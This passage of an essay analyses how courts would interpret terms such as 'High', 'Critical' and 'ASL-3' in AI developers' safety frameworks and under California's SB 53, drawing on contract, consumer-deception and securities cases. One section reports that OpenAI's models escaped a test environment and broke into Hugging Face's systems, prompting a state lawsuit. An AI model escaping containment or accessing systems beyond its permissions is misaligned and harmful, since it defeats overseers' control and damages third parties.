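# How courts would interpret technical terms in AI safety commitments

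## What the commitments say and how they come before a judge

AI safety commitments are public statements by AI developers about which model abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. Each large developer collects its commitments in a document called a safety framework. These frameworks use specialised terms, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" capability, Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". If someone sues over a broken commitment, a judge will need to decide what these terms mean, and that judge will probably know little about machine learning or microbiology.

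Judges often have to interpret technical terms in disputes over insurance policies, building contracts and commodity sales, and they have general rules for doing so. These rules fit AI commitments imperfectly, because the developers invented some of the vocabulary and most of the commitments are not contracts. California law is the most likely to matter, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered there. New York law is the next most likely, because commercial parties often choose it for their agreements.

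### How a threshold triggers safeguards

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with a safety framework. The count may be out of date, since the list cites older versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind texts. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability that trigger stated safeguards once a model reaches them. A developer identifies a way a model could cause mass harm, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, and describes the ability the model would need. It then tests new models for that ability and sets out what it will do if a test finds it. It may tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), limit what users can get from the model, or halt development.

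OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in biology needs security controls "meeting High standard", and before OpenAI releases it outside the company, it also needs safeguards against misuse that meet the same standard. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

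Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has a comparable biology threshold. It covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic undertakes to "maintain or improve on" its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifier guards (automated filters for dangerous exchanges), access controls for trusted users and several security measures. A separate column lists measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, and the company says explicitly that it cannot commit to following these unilaterally. A plaintiff who relies on this text would first have to show that the sentence in question belongs to Anthropic's own plans.

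In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the matching threshold is "CBRN uplift level 1", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Once a model does so, Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for the weights and releases the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable, with the help of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). Google DeepMind has more discretion here than OpenAI does, because it may also decide that its existing security is adequate, whatever the recommended level.

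The OpenAI text, dated April 2025, is the oldest of these and may be replaced. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it designated a model Critical for the first time, in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described new safety reviews and safety cases, but version 3 of the framework does not appear to have come out by then.

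### Coined, borrowed and evaluative terms

The vocabulary of these documents comes from different places, and the evidence that could settle a dispute differs accordingly.

A coined term is one the developer invented, and it has no meaning outside the developer's documents unless others adopt it. "AI Safety Level" is the clearest case. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces the name to the first version of Anthropic's policy, where it stood for the safeguards required at each level of capability. In 2023 the term also referred to the models themselves, but from October 2024 it covered only groups of safeguards. Anthropic now uses it for the safeguards on existing models, having given up fixed lists of controls for future ones. A dictionary would not help a judge interpret the term. "High" is also a coined term, although it looks like an everyday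 word. OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", so a reader who took the word to mean "fairly large" would misread it.

A borrowed term comes from an established field. "Zero-day exploit", for example, comes from computer security and means a method of attack that uses a software flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Many people outside OpenAI can testify to that meaning. Borrowed terms can also be slightly misstated. OpenAI's biology thresholds refer to a "CDC Class A" agent, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calls its most dangerous group of bioterrorism agents Category A. A court would very likely treat "Class" as a slip.

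An evaluative term calls for a judgement of degree, as when a commitment refers to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, a risk at an "acceptable level", or a "strong argument" for safety. Expertise in the field helps less with these terms, because two virologists can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree on whether the remaining risk is small enough.

Some terms combine an outside standard with a company's own measures. Google DeepMind bases its "Security Level 2+" on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, and adds measures of Google's own. In a footnote, it adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its concrete benchmarks, so a lawyer could not prove what the term requires by citing those benchmarks.

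OpenAI's High threshold for biology contains all three kinds in a single sentence. Roughly, a model reaches the threshold if it gives novices enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create known biological or chemical threats.

| OpenAI's words | Kind of term | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | Coined | What OpenAI's definition covers |
| "meaningful" | Evaluative | How much extra help is enough |
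| "counterfactual assistance" | Borrowed, from the study of cause and effect | What novices could have done without the model |
| "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | Coined yardstick | Which tools belong in the comparison |
| "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Coined, with an evaluative definition | Where a "basic" background ends |
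| "create known biological or chemical threats" | Borrowed, from biosecurity | Which agents count, and whether "create" includes release |

The first term to interpret is "meaningful". A trial might find that 5 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021 and that 8 in 100 could do so with the model. Even if nobody disputed those figures, a court would still have to decide whether the increase was "meaningful", because the sentence does not specify how large it must be.

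It is unclear whether the 2021 baseline includes language models, because OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, an early language model, that year. If GPT-3 is one of the "tools available", the new model has to improve on GPT-3 and a search engine together. Elsewhere in the Preparedness Framework, when OpenAI explains which risks it tracks, it compares them with what people could do with tools from about 2021 "but without access to frontier AI". That wording favours leaving language models out, although OpenAI could reply that GPT-3 is hardly frontier AI by present standards. Google DeepMind avoids the problem with a footnote that defines the baseline as a world without generative AI.

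"Novice" is odder, because the word ordinarily means a beginner, but OpenAI's definition includes people who already have some relevant training. It is unclear how much training, and OpenAI gives no example, whereas Anthropic, in its own threshold, gives undergraduate science and engineering degrees as an example of a basic technical background. "Create" ordinarily covers only making the thing, but the tests OpenAI describes in the same document cover five stages, from ideation to release, which gives some support to a wider reading.

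### The rules a judge would start from

American courts judge meaning objectively, by asking what a reasonable person in the reader's position would have understood by the words. They give little or no weight to an intention the writer never showed. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Hotchkiss v. National City Bank* (1911) that even if twenty bishops swore that a party had meant something unusual by his words, the court would hold him to the usual meaning, unless there was a mutual mistake or something similar.

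The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that courts often follow though it does not bind them, has a more qualified version. Under section 201, a meaning that both parties shared governs, even if it is an unusual one. If they understood a term differently, one party's meaning prevails when the other knew or had reason to know of it, and the first neither knew nor had reason to know of the other's. Applied to a safety framework, this mostly works against the developer. A company that publishes a framework has reason to know how readers will understand it, while readers seldom have reason to know of an understanding that stayed inside the company. If OpenAI's staff privately took "novice" to mean somebody with a doctorate, their testimony about that would do little to help OpenAI.

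Under Section 202, courts also read a writing as a whole, in light of its circumstances and purpose, so the passage on "frontier AI" can affect how they interpret the 2021 yardstick in a different part of the document. They give words their generally prevailing meaning unless the parties showed a different intention, and they give technical terms their technical meaning when the parties use them in a transaction within the technical field.

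California's Civil Code has similar rules. Under section 1644, courts give the words of a contract their "ordinary and popular sense", unless the parties used them in a technical sense or usage has given them a special meaning, which then governs. Under section 1645, courts read technical words as people in the relevant profession or business usually understand them, "unless clearly used in a different sense".

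These rules work well for borrowed terms, because a court can ask the relevant profession what they mean, as it could ask security researchers what a zero-day exploit is. For a coined term, there may be no profession whose understanding counts, so the court has to rely on the developer's definitions and the rest of the document. Evaluative terms are mostly ordinary English, so sections 1644 and 1645 give the judge little help with them. If the meaning is still uncertain, a court may interpret the term against the party that drafted it.

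### Legal routes to a ruling

Publishing a framework does not by itself give anybody a right to sue over it. A claimant needs a cause of action, and there are five plausible ones:

- Contract, if the developer has written the framework into an agreement with a customer, an investor or a government, or if a court accepts that the published text was itself an offer that somebody took up. The second theory is much the harder to win.
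- Promissory estoppel, under which a court can enforce a promise without a contract. The developer must reasonably have expected somebody to rely on the promise, the claimant must actually have relied on it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice.
- Consumer deception, under California's Unfair Competition Law, section 349 of New York's General Business Law, or the federal ban on deceptive practices that the Federal Trade Commission enforces.
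- Securities fraud, if the developer misled investors about a material fact, for instance by telling them that it was following its framework when it knew otherwise.
- Statute, where a legislature has made compliance with the framework a duty.

The type of claim also determines whether a court reads the words as a contracting partner, an ordinary consumer or a reasonable investor would understand them. The Civil Code sections above are rules for contracts, so a court hearing one of the other claims would use them only to the extent that they fit that claim.

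### What SB 53 adds

The statutory route is new. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses and reviews safeguards, and protects unreleased model weights. The legislature defined catastrophic risk (roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident) but left the thresholds to the developers. Developers must also review the framework every year, publish material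 changes with reasons within 30 days, report on each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

SB 53 may not cover a company's best-known safety framework. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the act, and Anthropic also puts the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's two documents sometimes differ only slightly. Tier 2 of the CBRN scale in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the High biology sentence from the better-known framework almost word for word, including "meaningful counterfactual assistance", so most of the puzzles in the table above also arise under the statute.

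A developer that fails to publish its framework, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. A million dollars is not much to a company of the size the act covers, though penalties for multiple violations can add up.

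SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the developer manages it, and about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The text has no matching defence for breach of the separate duty to comply with the framework. Suppose OpenAI announced that its safeguards met the framework, on a reading of "sufficiently minimize" that a court later rejected. OpenAI could defeat a charge of false statement by showing that its reading was honest and reasonable. To defeat a charge of non-compliance, it would have to show that its reading was right, or persuade the court that the framework left the decision to OpenAI.

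New York and Illinois also have laws that deal with safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's act.

### No known ruling yet

No court is known to have interpreted a framework term. This is based on press coverage up to mid-November 2026, and trial courts decide some questions in unreported orders. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it would not be surprising if no court had ruled yet.

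The closest case so far began on 16 November 2026, when California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An investigation followed, and at the end of September the Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

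California's suit against OpenAI rests on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, and that he wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53 or a dispute over a defined term such as High or Critical, so the case could well end without a ruling on one.

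## Identify the text, the version and the reader who counts

Before a judge can interpret "Critical" or "AI Safety Level 3", the parties have to settle which document the claim rests on, which version applied, and which reader's understanding the law protects. Any of these questions can decide a case, even if the parties agree on what the model can do.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has had two safety frameworks since 28 May 2026, when it published the Frontier Governance Framework alongside the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). In its announcement, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies parts of that approach to specific legal obligations. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework, so a court would start with that document if California's Attorney General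 sued over non-compliance.

The choice of document can change what OpenAI has committed to do, as its top cybersecurity threshold shows. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework use nearly the same words for a model that can build working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". In the Preparedness Framework, this level is called Critical, and reaching it triggers OpenAI's commitment to halt development. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it is called Tier 3, and OpenAI makes no commitment to halt. It commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until extra measures "sufficiently minimize risk".

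The Attorney General might still argue that OpenAI had a duty to halt. OpenAI also writes that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which could imply that a model with unacceptable risk may not be. The inference is fair, but a court would probably want clearer words before holding that OpenAI had to stop training a model.

OpenAI also sets a different level of harm in each document. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means thousands of people dying or suffering grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risks in the Frontier Governance Framework include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Suppose a model helped criminals disable hospital computers across a state, and 200 patients died. That would count under the newer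 document but fall well short of "severe harm" in the older one. Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk under the Preparedness Framework might therefore be inadequate under the Frontier Governance Framework, even though both documents use that phrase.

One level down, the Preparedness Framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Tier 2 repeats this, but also describes it as a way of giving "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The added words would let OpenAI argue, as it could not under the Preparedness Framework, that the Attorney General has to prove this uplift separately. The Attorney General would reply that removing the bottlenecks is the uplift.

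The two frameworks also differ in coverage. OpenAI applies the Frontier Governance Framework to models it has deployed externally, and to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The Preparedness Framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and sometimes a model still in development. The Frontier Governance Framework has a provisional section on harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

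A claimant under SB 53 would therefore want to incorporate the Preparedness Framework by reference. California courts allow this if the reference is clear and unequivocal, the other party's attention was drawn to it and that party accepted it, and the text is easily available. In the introduction to the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment governance. There is a reasonable case that this appendix is incorporated. The case for the rest is weaker, because OpenAI also says in the introduction that it will use the Preparedness Framework for, among other things, practices that go beyond current legal requirements. That suggests it meant to keep those practices out of the statutory document. A court would probably not incorporate the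 duty to halt, but it could still use the Preparedness Framework to interpret terms that appear in both documents.

The Preparedness Framework still matters in other kinds of legal claim. OpenAI tells the public that it follows the framework, and it designated its Astra model Critical under it in September. If OpenAI did not in fact follow the framework, a consumer or an investor might sue for deception. A customer could sue for breach of contract if the agreement incorporated the framework by name.

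The position before 28 May is less certain. SB 53 had been in force since January, so OpenAI already needed a published framework. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. The group also said that California law now made those commitments binding. The dispute was about the Preparedness Framework. No court has confirmed that this document was OpenAI's framework under the act, but OpenAI would have had little to gain by denying it. If it was not, and no other document filled the role, OpenAI had failed to publish the framework that the act required.

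The Preparedness Framework is therefore the best candidate for the text that governed conduct between January and late May. If it did govern, the commitment to halt development at Critical was enforceable under SB 53 for those months, and OpenAI reduced its statutory duties when it published the new document.

### Amendments

Developers often amend their frameworks, usually without asking anyone outside the company. OpenAI called the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), "a living document". This gives readers notice that the text may change, but it does not settle whether a change affects someone who has already relied on the earlier text.

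Two California cases address whether an employer can withdraw or change a policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had promised its managers job security unless a change materially affected its business plan, then later withdrew the promise. The California Supreme Court held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits. In *Shaw v. Regents of the University of California* (1997), the promise had become part of a signed agreement. Shaw, a strawberry breeder at the university, had signed a patent agreement that referred to the university's patent policy, which gave inventors half of the net royalties. The university later adopted a policy with a smaller share and tried to apply it to him. The Court of Appeal held the university to the earlier policy.

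By analogy, a developer may weaken its public framework for the future, but the change doesn't bind a customer whose contract already incorporates the earlier version, unless the contract allows it.

SB 53 does not prohibit a developer from weakening its framework, as long as the developer publishes the change within 30 days. OpenAI repeats this deadline in its Frontier Governance Framework and commits to presenting material updates to a board committee "for oversight", but does not say that the committee must approve them.

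Within the 30 days, OpenAI could adopt a weaker safeguard on 1 June, release a model under it on 10 June and publish the change on 30 June. On a literal reading, it would have complied with its framework throughout. The Attorney General would answer that the act is about published frameworks, so the old text governed until 30 June. The second reading fits the purpose of a transparency law better, since nobody outside OpenAI could have read the new text when the model was released, but a court could accept either.

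In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated back to 2023, when it designated Astra Critical. A court would be unlikely to treat the missing update as a breach, because "we expect" is a forecast. But a judge would have to apply to Astra a text that OpenAI had not intended to use for a model at that level.

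Which version applies depends on the type of claim. In a contract claim, it is the one the parties agreed to. In a deception claim, it is usually the one the consumer saw or the one informing investors at the time. Under SB 53, it is the one in force when the developer acted. It helps claimants to keep dated copies, because a company's website may show only the latest text.

### References to outside standards

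A commitment can also change without an amendment if it refers to an outside standard that somebody else later revises. Fixed incorporation adopts the standard as it stood on a particular date, while changing, or "ambulatory", incorporation also adopts later revisions.

Some of OpenAI's references are plainly fixed. Its High threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, compares a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers with their "2024 baseline". Others could be read as either fixed or changing. The top biology thresholds in both frameworks cover a model that can complete the full production cycle of a "regulated" biological threat without human intervention. If the reference is read as changing, the threshold expands when the government adds a pathogen to its list of regulated agents, without any action by OpenAI. OpenAI also says in the Frontier Governance Framework that its security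 program is "aligned with" ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, without naming an edition.

People have argued publicly about this distinction in OpenAI's contract with the US Department of War. Under the clause OpenAI published, the department may use the company's AI "for all lawful purposes", but the AI will not direct autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI said the contract refers to these laws and policies as they exist today, so its limits would still apply if the laws or policies later changed. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said the company had intended to refer to "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

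Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published clause does not freeze the law. The limit on autonomous weapons contains no date. Another part of the clause cites a department directive of 25 January 2023, but on their reading that sentence only describes the directive and does not oblige anybody to keep to it. Parties who want to freeze the law can write an express freezing clause, as they do in some international investment agreements, but the published text contains none.

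Howard and Versweyveld also rely on a line of Supreme Court cases. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railroad had settled a couple's injury claim by giving them free lifetime passes, and Congress later banned free passes. The Court refused to enforce the settlement. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings institutions that took over failing ones, and Congress later withdrew it. As Howard and Versweyveld read the case, a clause requiring the institutions to comply with applicable law included later changes to that law.

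Howard and Versweyveld's argument from the wording is good, but the cases support it less than they suggest. *Mottley* was about a promise that had become illegal to keep. If the government relaxed its rules on autonomous weapons, the department could still lawfully keep a human in control, so a contract that required this would not conflict with the new rules. In *Winstar*, the Court held the government liable to the savings institutions for breach, even though Congress had been free to change the law. Howard and Versweyveld accept that damages are a separate question. But if damages are available, a company can protect itself against a change in the rules, provided it negotiates that protection into the contract.

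California also has a contrary default rule. In *Swenson v. File* (1970), the state's Supreme Court said that later laws do not ordinarily become part of a contract unless the contract's language clearly shows that the parties intended this. The rule would matter for a commercial AI agreement under California law, but it would not govern a federal defence contract.

For the defence contract, the more likely reading is still that the limit changes as law and policy change, because it applies wherever law or policy "requires" human control, and "requires" most naturally refers to the time of use. Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended would help mainly if the department knew, or had reason to know, of that intention when it signed.

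### Anthropic's change to ASL-3

A developer can also revise its own standard shortly before having to meet it. Before May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered attacks by its own employees. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. The standard still covered what Anthropic called basic insider risk, meaning the risk from insiders who have no access to the systems that process model weights. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute.

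A claim based only on the public policy would have been weak because SB 53 did not exist yet and the new standard was in force on 22 May.

The result might be different for a customer with a contract. Suppose that in April 2025 Anthropic had promised a bank that it would apply "the ASL-3 Security Standard" to any model that required it. Anthropic owed the bank protection against theft by an employee with access to the weights only if the promise meant the standard as it stood in April. *Shaw* favours the bank, which would hardly have agreed to a promise that Anthropic could weaken whenever it liked. If the contract had said "as amended from time to time", the bank would probably lose, unless it could show that Anthropic had used its power to amend in bad faith. The eight days would be useful evidence of bad faith, but hardly enough to prove it.

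The change could also matter in a deception claim. After 14 May, Anthropic could accurately say that a model had ASL-3 security under the current policy, but someone who had learned the term from the earlier version would have expected more protection than Anthropic was promising. Whether that person's understanding matters depends on which reader the law protects.

### Whose understanding counts

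In a deception case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks how consumers acting reasonably would understand a claim. If the company aimed the claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The company's own understanding is not a defence, even if sincere.

Zoom, the video-meeting company, advertised "end-to-end encryption" for years, including in guides for healthcare customers. In computer security, the term means that only the people communicating hold the keys needed to read what they send, but Zoom's own servers held keys that could have given it access to most meetings. In March 2020, a spokesperson told the news site The Intercept that the company used the phrase for encryption from one Zoom end point to another, apparently counting Zoom's servers as end points. The company soon conceded that this differed from the commonly accepted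 definition.

In November 2020, the FTC charged Zoom with deception, relying on the accepted meaning of the phrase. Zoom settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to set up a security program. No court ruled on the phrase, so the case is only modest authority. But Zoom's reading would have been hard to defend, because both a security engineer and an ordinary user would have expected that Zoom itself could not listen in.

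An AI developer would have a problem similar to Zoom's if it gave a borrowed term a private meaning. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that "model execution is sandboxed", which means that the company's models run in an isolated environment. OpenAI would have this problem if it privately used "sandboxed" for environments with an open internet connection, especially because the framework also says that outgoing connections are restricted by default.

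The technical and popular meanings led to the same result in Zoom's case, but they conflicted in *ECM BioFilms v. FTC*, decided by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in 2017. ECM sold an additive that it claimed made plastic "biodegradable". It argued for a scientific sense of the word, in which living organisms break a material down, however long that takes. The FTC focused on what consumers expected, and much of the case was about surveys.

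Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale who testified for the FTC's staff, used Google Consumer Surveys to ask people how long a plastic package labelled biodegradable would take to decompose. ECM's expert ran a telephone survey and criticized Frederick's methods. The administrative law judge who first heard the case gave Frederick's survey little weight and found that the staff had not proved an implied claim about time. The FTC's commissioners disagreed, finding that at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers would expect the plastic to break down completely within five years of disposal, and ECM could not show that it would. The Sixth Circuit upheld this finding because substantial evidence supported it.

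A developer can thus use a word exactly as scientists do and still deceive consumers. Consumers' understanding also counted even though ECM sold to plastics manufacturers, because ECM had given those manufacturers materials for passing the claim on. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that gives its business customers a safety claim to repeat may be responsible for how those businesses' users understand it.

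Surveys would be less useful for coined terms. Most consumers have never come across "ASL-3", so their answers would be guesses, and some would probably take "High capability" as praise. A court would learn more from a survey that tested the plain English around the term, such as a claim that a model has strong protections against misuse.

In securities fraud cases, the reader who counts is instead a reasonable investor, and the question is whether that investor would have considered the misstated fact important. The leading example for technical claims is *SEC v. SolarWinds*, brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, had published a Security Statement on its website describing its access controls, password rules and other practices. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia later inserted malicious code into its software.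 In 2023, the SEC sued the company and Timothy Brown, its head of information security.

In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds but allowed the fraud claims over the Security Statement to proceed. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds gave many employees administrative rights they did not need and did not enforce its password rules; one password was "solarwinds123". If those allegations were true, the company's specific statements about access and passwords were false. The Security Statement was meant for customers, but that did not defeat the claims, since investors could read it too.

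The SEC never had to prove these allegations at trial. On 20 November 2025, it agreed with both defendants to dismiss the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. It said the dismissal was an exercise of its discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The 2024 decision therefore shows that technical statements on a website can support a fraud claim, but not that these particular statements were fraudulent.

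OpenAI makes comparable statements in the Frontier Governance Framework. It says it encrypts model weights at rest and in transit, and that its access controls include multi-factor authentication and approval by more than one person. Security engineers could tell a court what those terms mean and whether the statements were true. The court would then ask whether a reasonable investor would have cared. An investor's lack of expertise would not excuse a false statement about encryption.

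No court has yet decided whose understanding counts under SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) put the framework duties in the state's Business and Professions Code, outside the Civil Code's rules for contracts. OpenAI wrote in the Preparedness Framework that it wanted "the public, governments, and our industry peers" to be able to trust that it adheres to the framework, so the intended audience is broad.

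Environmental permits offer a possible analogy. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. County of Los Angeles* (2013), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit interpreted a water-pollution permit as it would a contract, starting with the plain language. There is even less reason to let an AI developer rely on a private meaning, because the developer writes its own framework, whereas a government agency writes the permit. A California court would probably give borrowed terms their technical sense and read the rest as an informed outsider would.

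The table gives the resulting test for each legal route. For SB 53, the reader is a prediction.

| Legal route | Relevant reader | Resulting test |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A reasonable person in the other party's position | What would that person have understood when the parties agreed, including any technical sense they both used? |
| Promissory estoppel | The person who relied on the promise | Should the developer have expected that person to rely on this meaning, and was it reasonable to do so? |
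| Consumer deception | A reasonable consumer, or a reasonable member of the group the developer was addressing | Was the claim likely to mislead that reader about something that mattered to them? |
| Securities fraud | A reasonable investor | Was the statement false or misleading, would the investor have thought it important, and did the developer know or recklessly ignore the truth? |
| SB 53: duty to comply | Probably an informed outsider | Did the developer do what its framework required at the time? |
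| SB 53: ban on false statements | Probably an informed outsider | Was the statement materially false or misleading and, if the good-faith exemption is available, was it honest and reasonable? |

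## Apply the developer's own definitions

Once the parties have settled which text applies and whose understanding counts, the judge checks whether the developer defined the term. If so, the definition normally overrides the term's ordinary meaning and any trade meaning, because readers can see that the developer chose a special sense.

Courts follow definitions even when the result is odd. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a company had dismissed an employee after he reported suspected securities violations to his managers. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the US Supreme Court held that the act's protection against retaliation did not cover him, even though most people would call him a whistleblower. Courts treat definitions in contracts in much the same way as those in statutes.

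A developer's definition can prevail over expert testimony about a term borrowed from another field. If a framework defined "zero-day exploit" as an attack on any flaw less than 90 days old, a court hearing a contract claim would probably apply that definition even if security researchers testified that nobody in their field uses the phrase that way. In a deception claim, the court could decline to apply it, because a consumer who saw the phrase in an advertisement may never have seen the definition in an appendix.

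### One attack or two

The World Trade Center insurance litigation shows how much money can depend on a definition. In 2001, Silverstein Properties took a 99-year lease on the complex, and about two dozen insurers agreed to cover it for roughly $3.5 billion "per occurrence". On 11 September, two hijacked planes hit the towers sixteen minutes apart. The loss far exceeded $3.5 billion, so Silverstein could recover up to $7 billion if the attacks were two occurrences. *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (OpenJurist), the 2003 opinion of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, gives these figures.

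Only one insurer had issued a final policy by the day of the attacks. Most of the others had only agreed to binders, temporary contracts that omit many terms, so the court had to work out which terms each binder included. Hartford, Royal and St. Paul had all received a draft policy, the WilProp form, from Silverstein's broker, Willis. The form defined an occurrence as all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes". The court held that two crashes under a single coordinated plan were at least a series of similar causes, so the attacks were one occurrence for these three insurers, and they won without a trial. GlobeSt's *Jury Must Decide Occurrence Issue* (2003) put their share at $112 million, about 3% of the coverage.

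Travelers had insisted on its own form, which did not define "occurrence". Silverstein argued that the word had a single settled meaning under New York law, the direct physical cause of a loss, and that there had been two occurrences under that meaning. The Second Circuit disagreed, found the word ambiguous, and left its meaning to a jury, which could consider the negotiations and the customs of the insurance trade.

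The remaining insurers went to trial in two phases. In the first, the jury found that all but three of them had followed the WilProp form (Cozen O'Connor, *Insurance Coverage Observer*, 2007). In the second, on 6 December 2004, a jury found that the attacks were two occurrences under the policies without that form's definition of "occurrence". The second verdict was worth up to $1.1 billion more to Silverstein (Pasich, *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*, 2005). The Second Circuit affirmed both verdicts in October 2006. Silverstein's maximum recovery was therefore about $4.6 billion, and the same attacks counted as one occurrence under some policies and two under others.

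Silverstein's own broker supplied the definition that cost Silverstein so much. Before the attacks, a broad definition favored Silverstein because fewer occurrences meant fewer deductibles. The court saw no reason to release Silverstein from the definition once it became expensive. It also held that St. Paul had contracted on the WilProp form even though St. Paul's underwriter had not reviewed it, so a party can benefit from a definition it never studied. An AI developer could expect the same treatment if it defined a threshold broadly to look cautious and later found that the definition covered its most profitable model.

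SB 53 has a similar gap. Its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to a single incident, but the act does not define "incident" on its own. Suppose a model helps criminals attack four hospitals in one night, and 20 patients die at each. The 80 deaths exceed the threshold if the attacks count as one incident, but not if they count as four separate incidents. A developer could reduce the doubt by writing a WilProp-style definition into its framework, although that would not change the statute's meaning.

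### Where a definition stops helping

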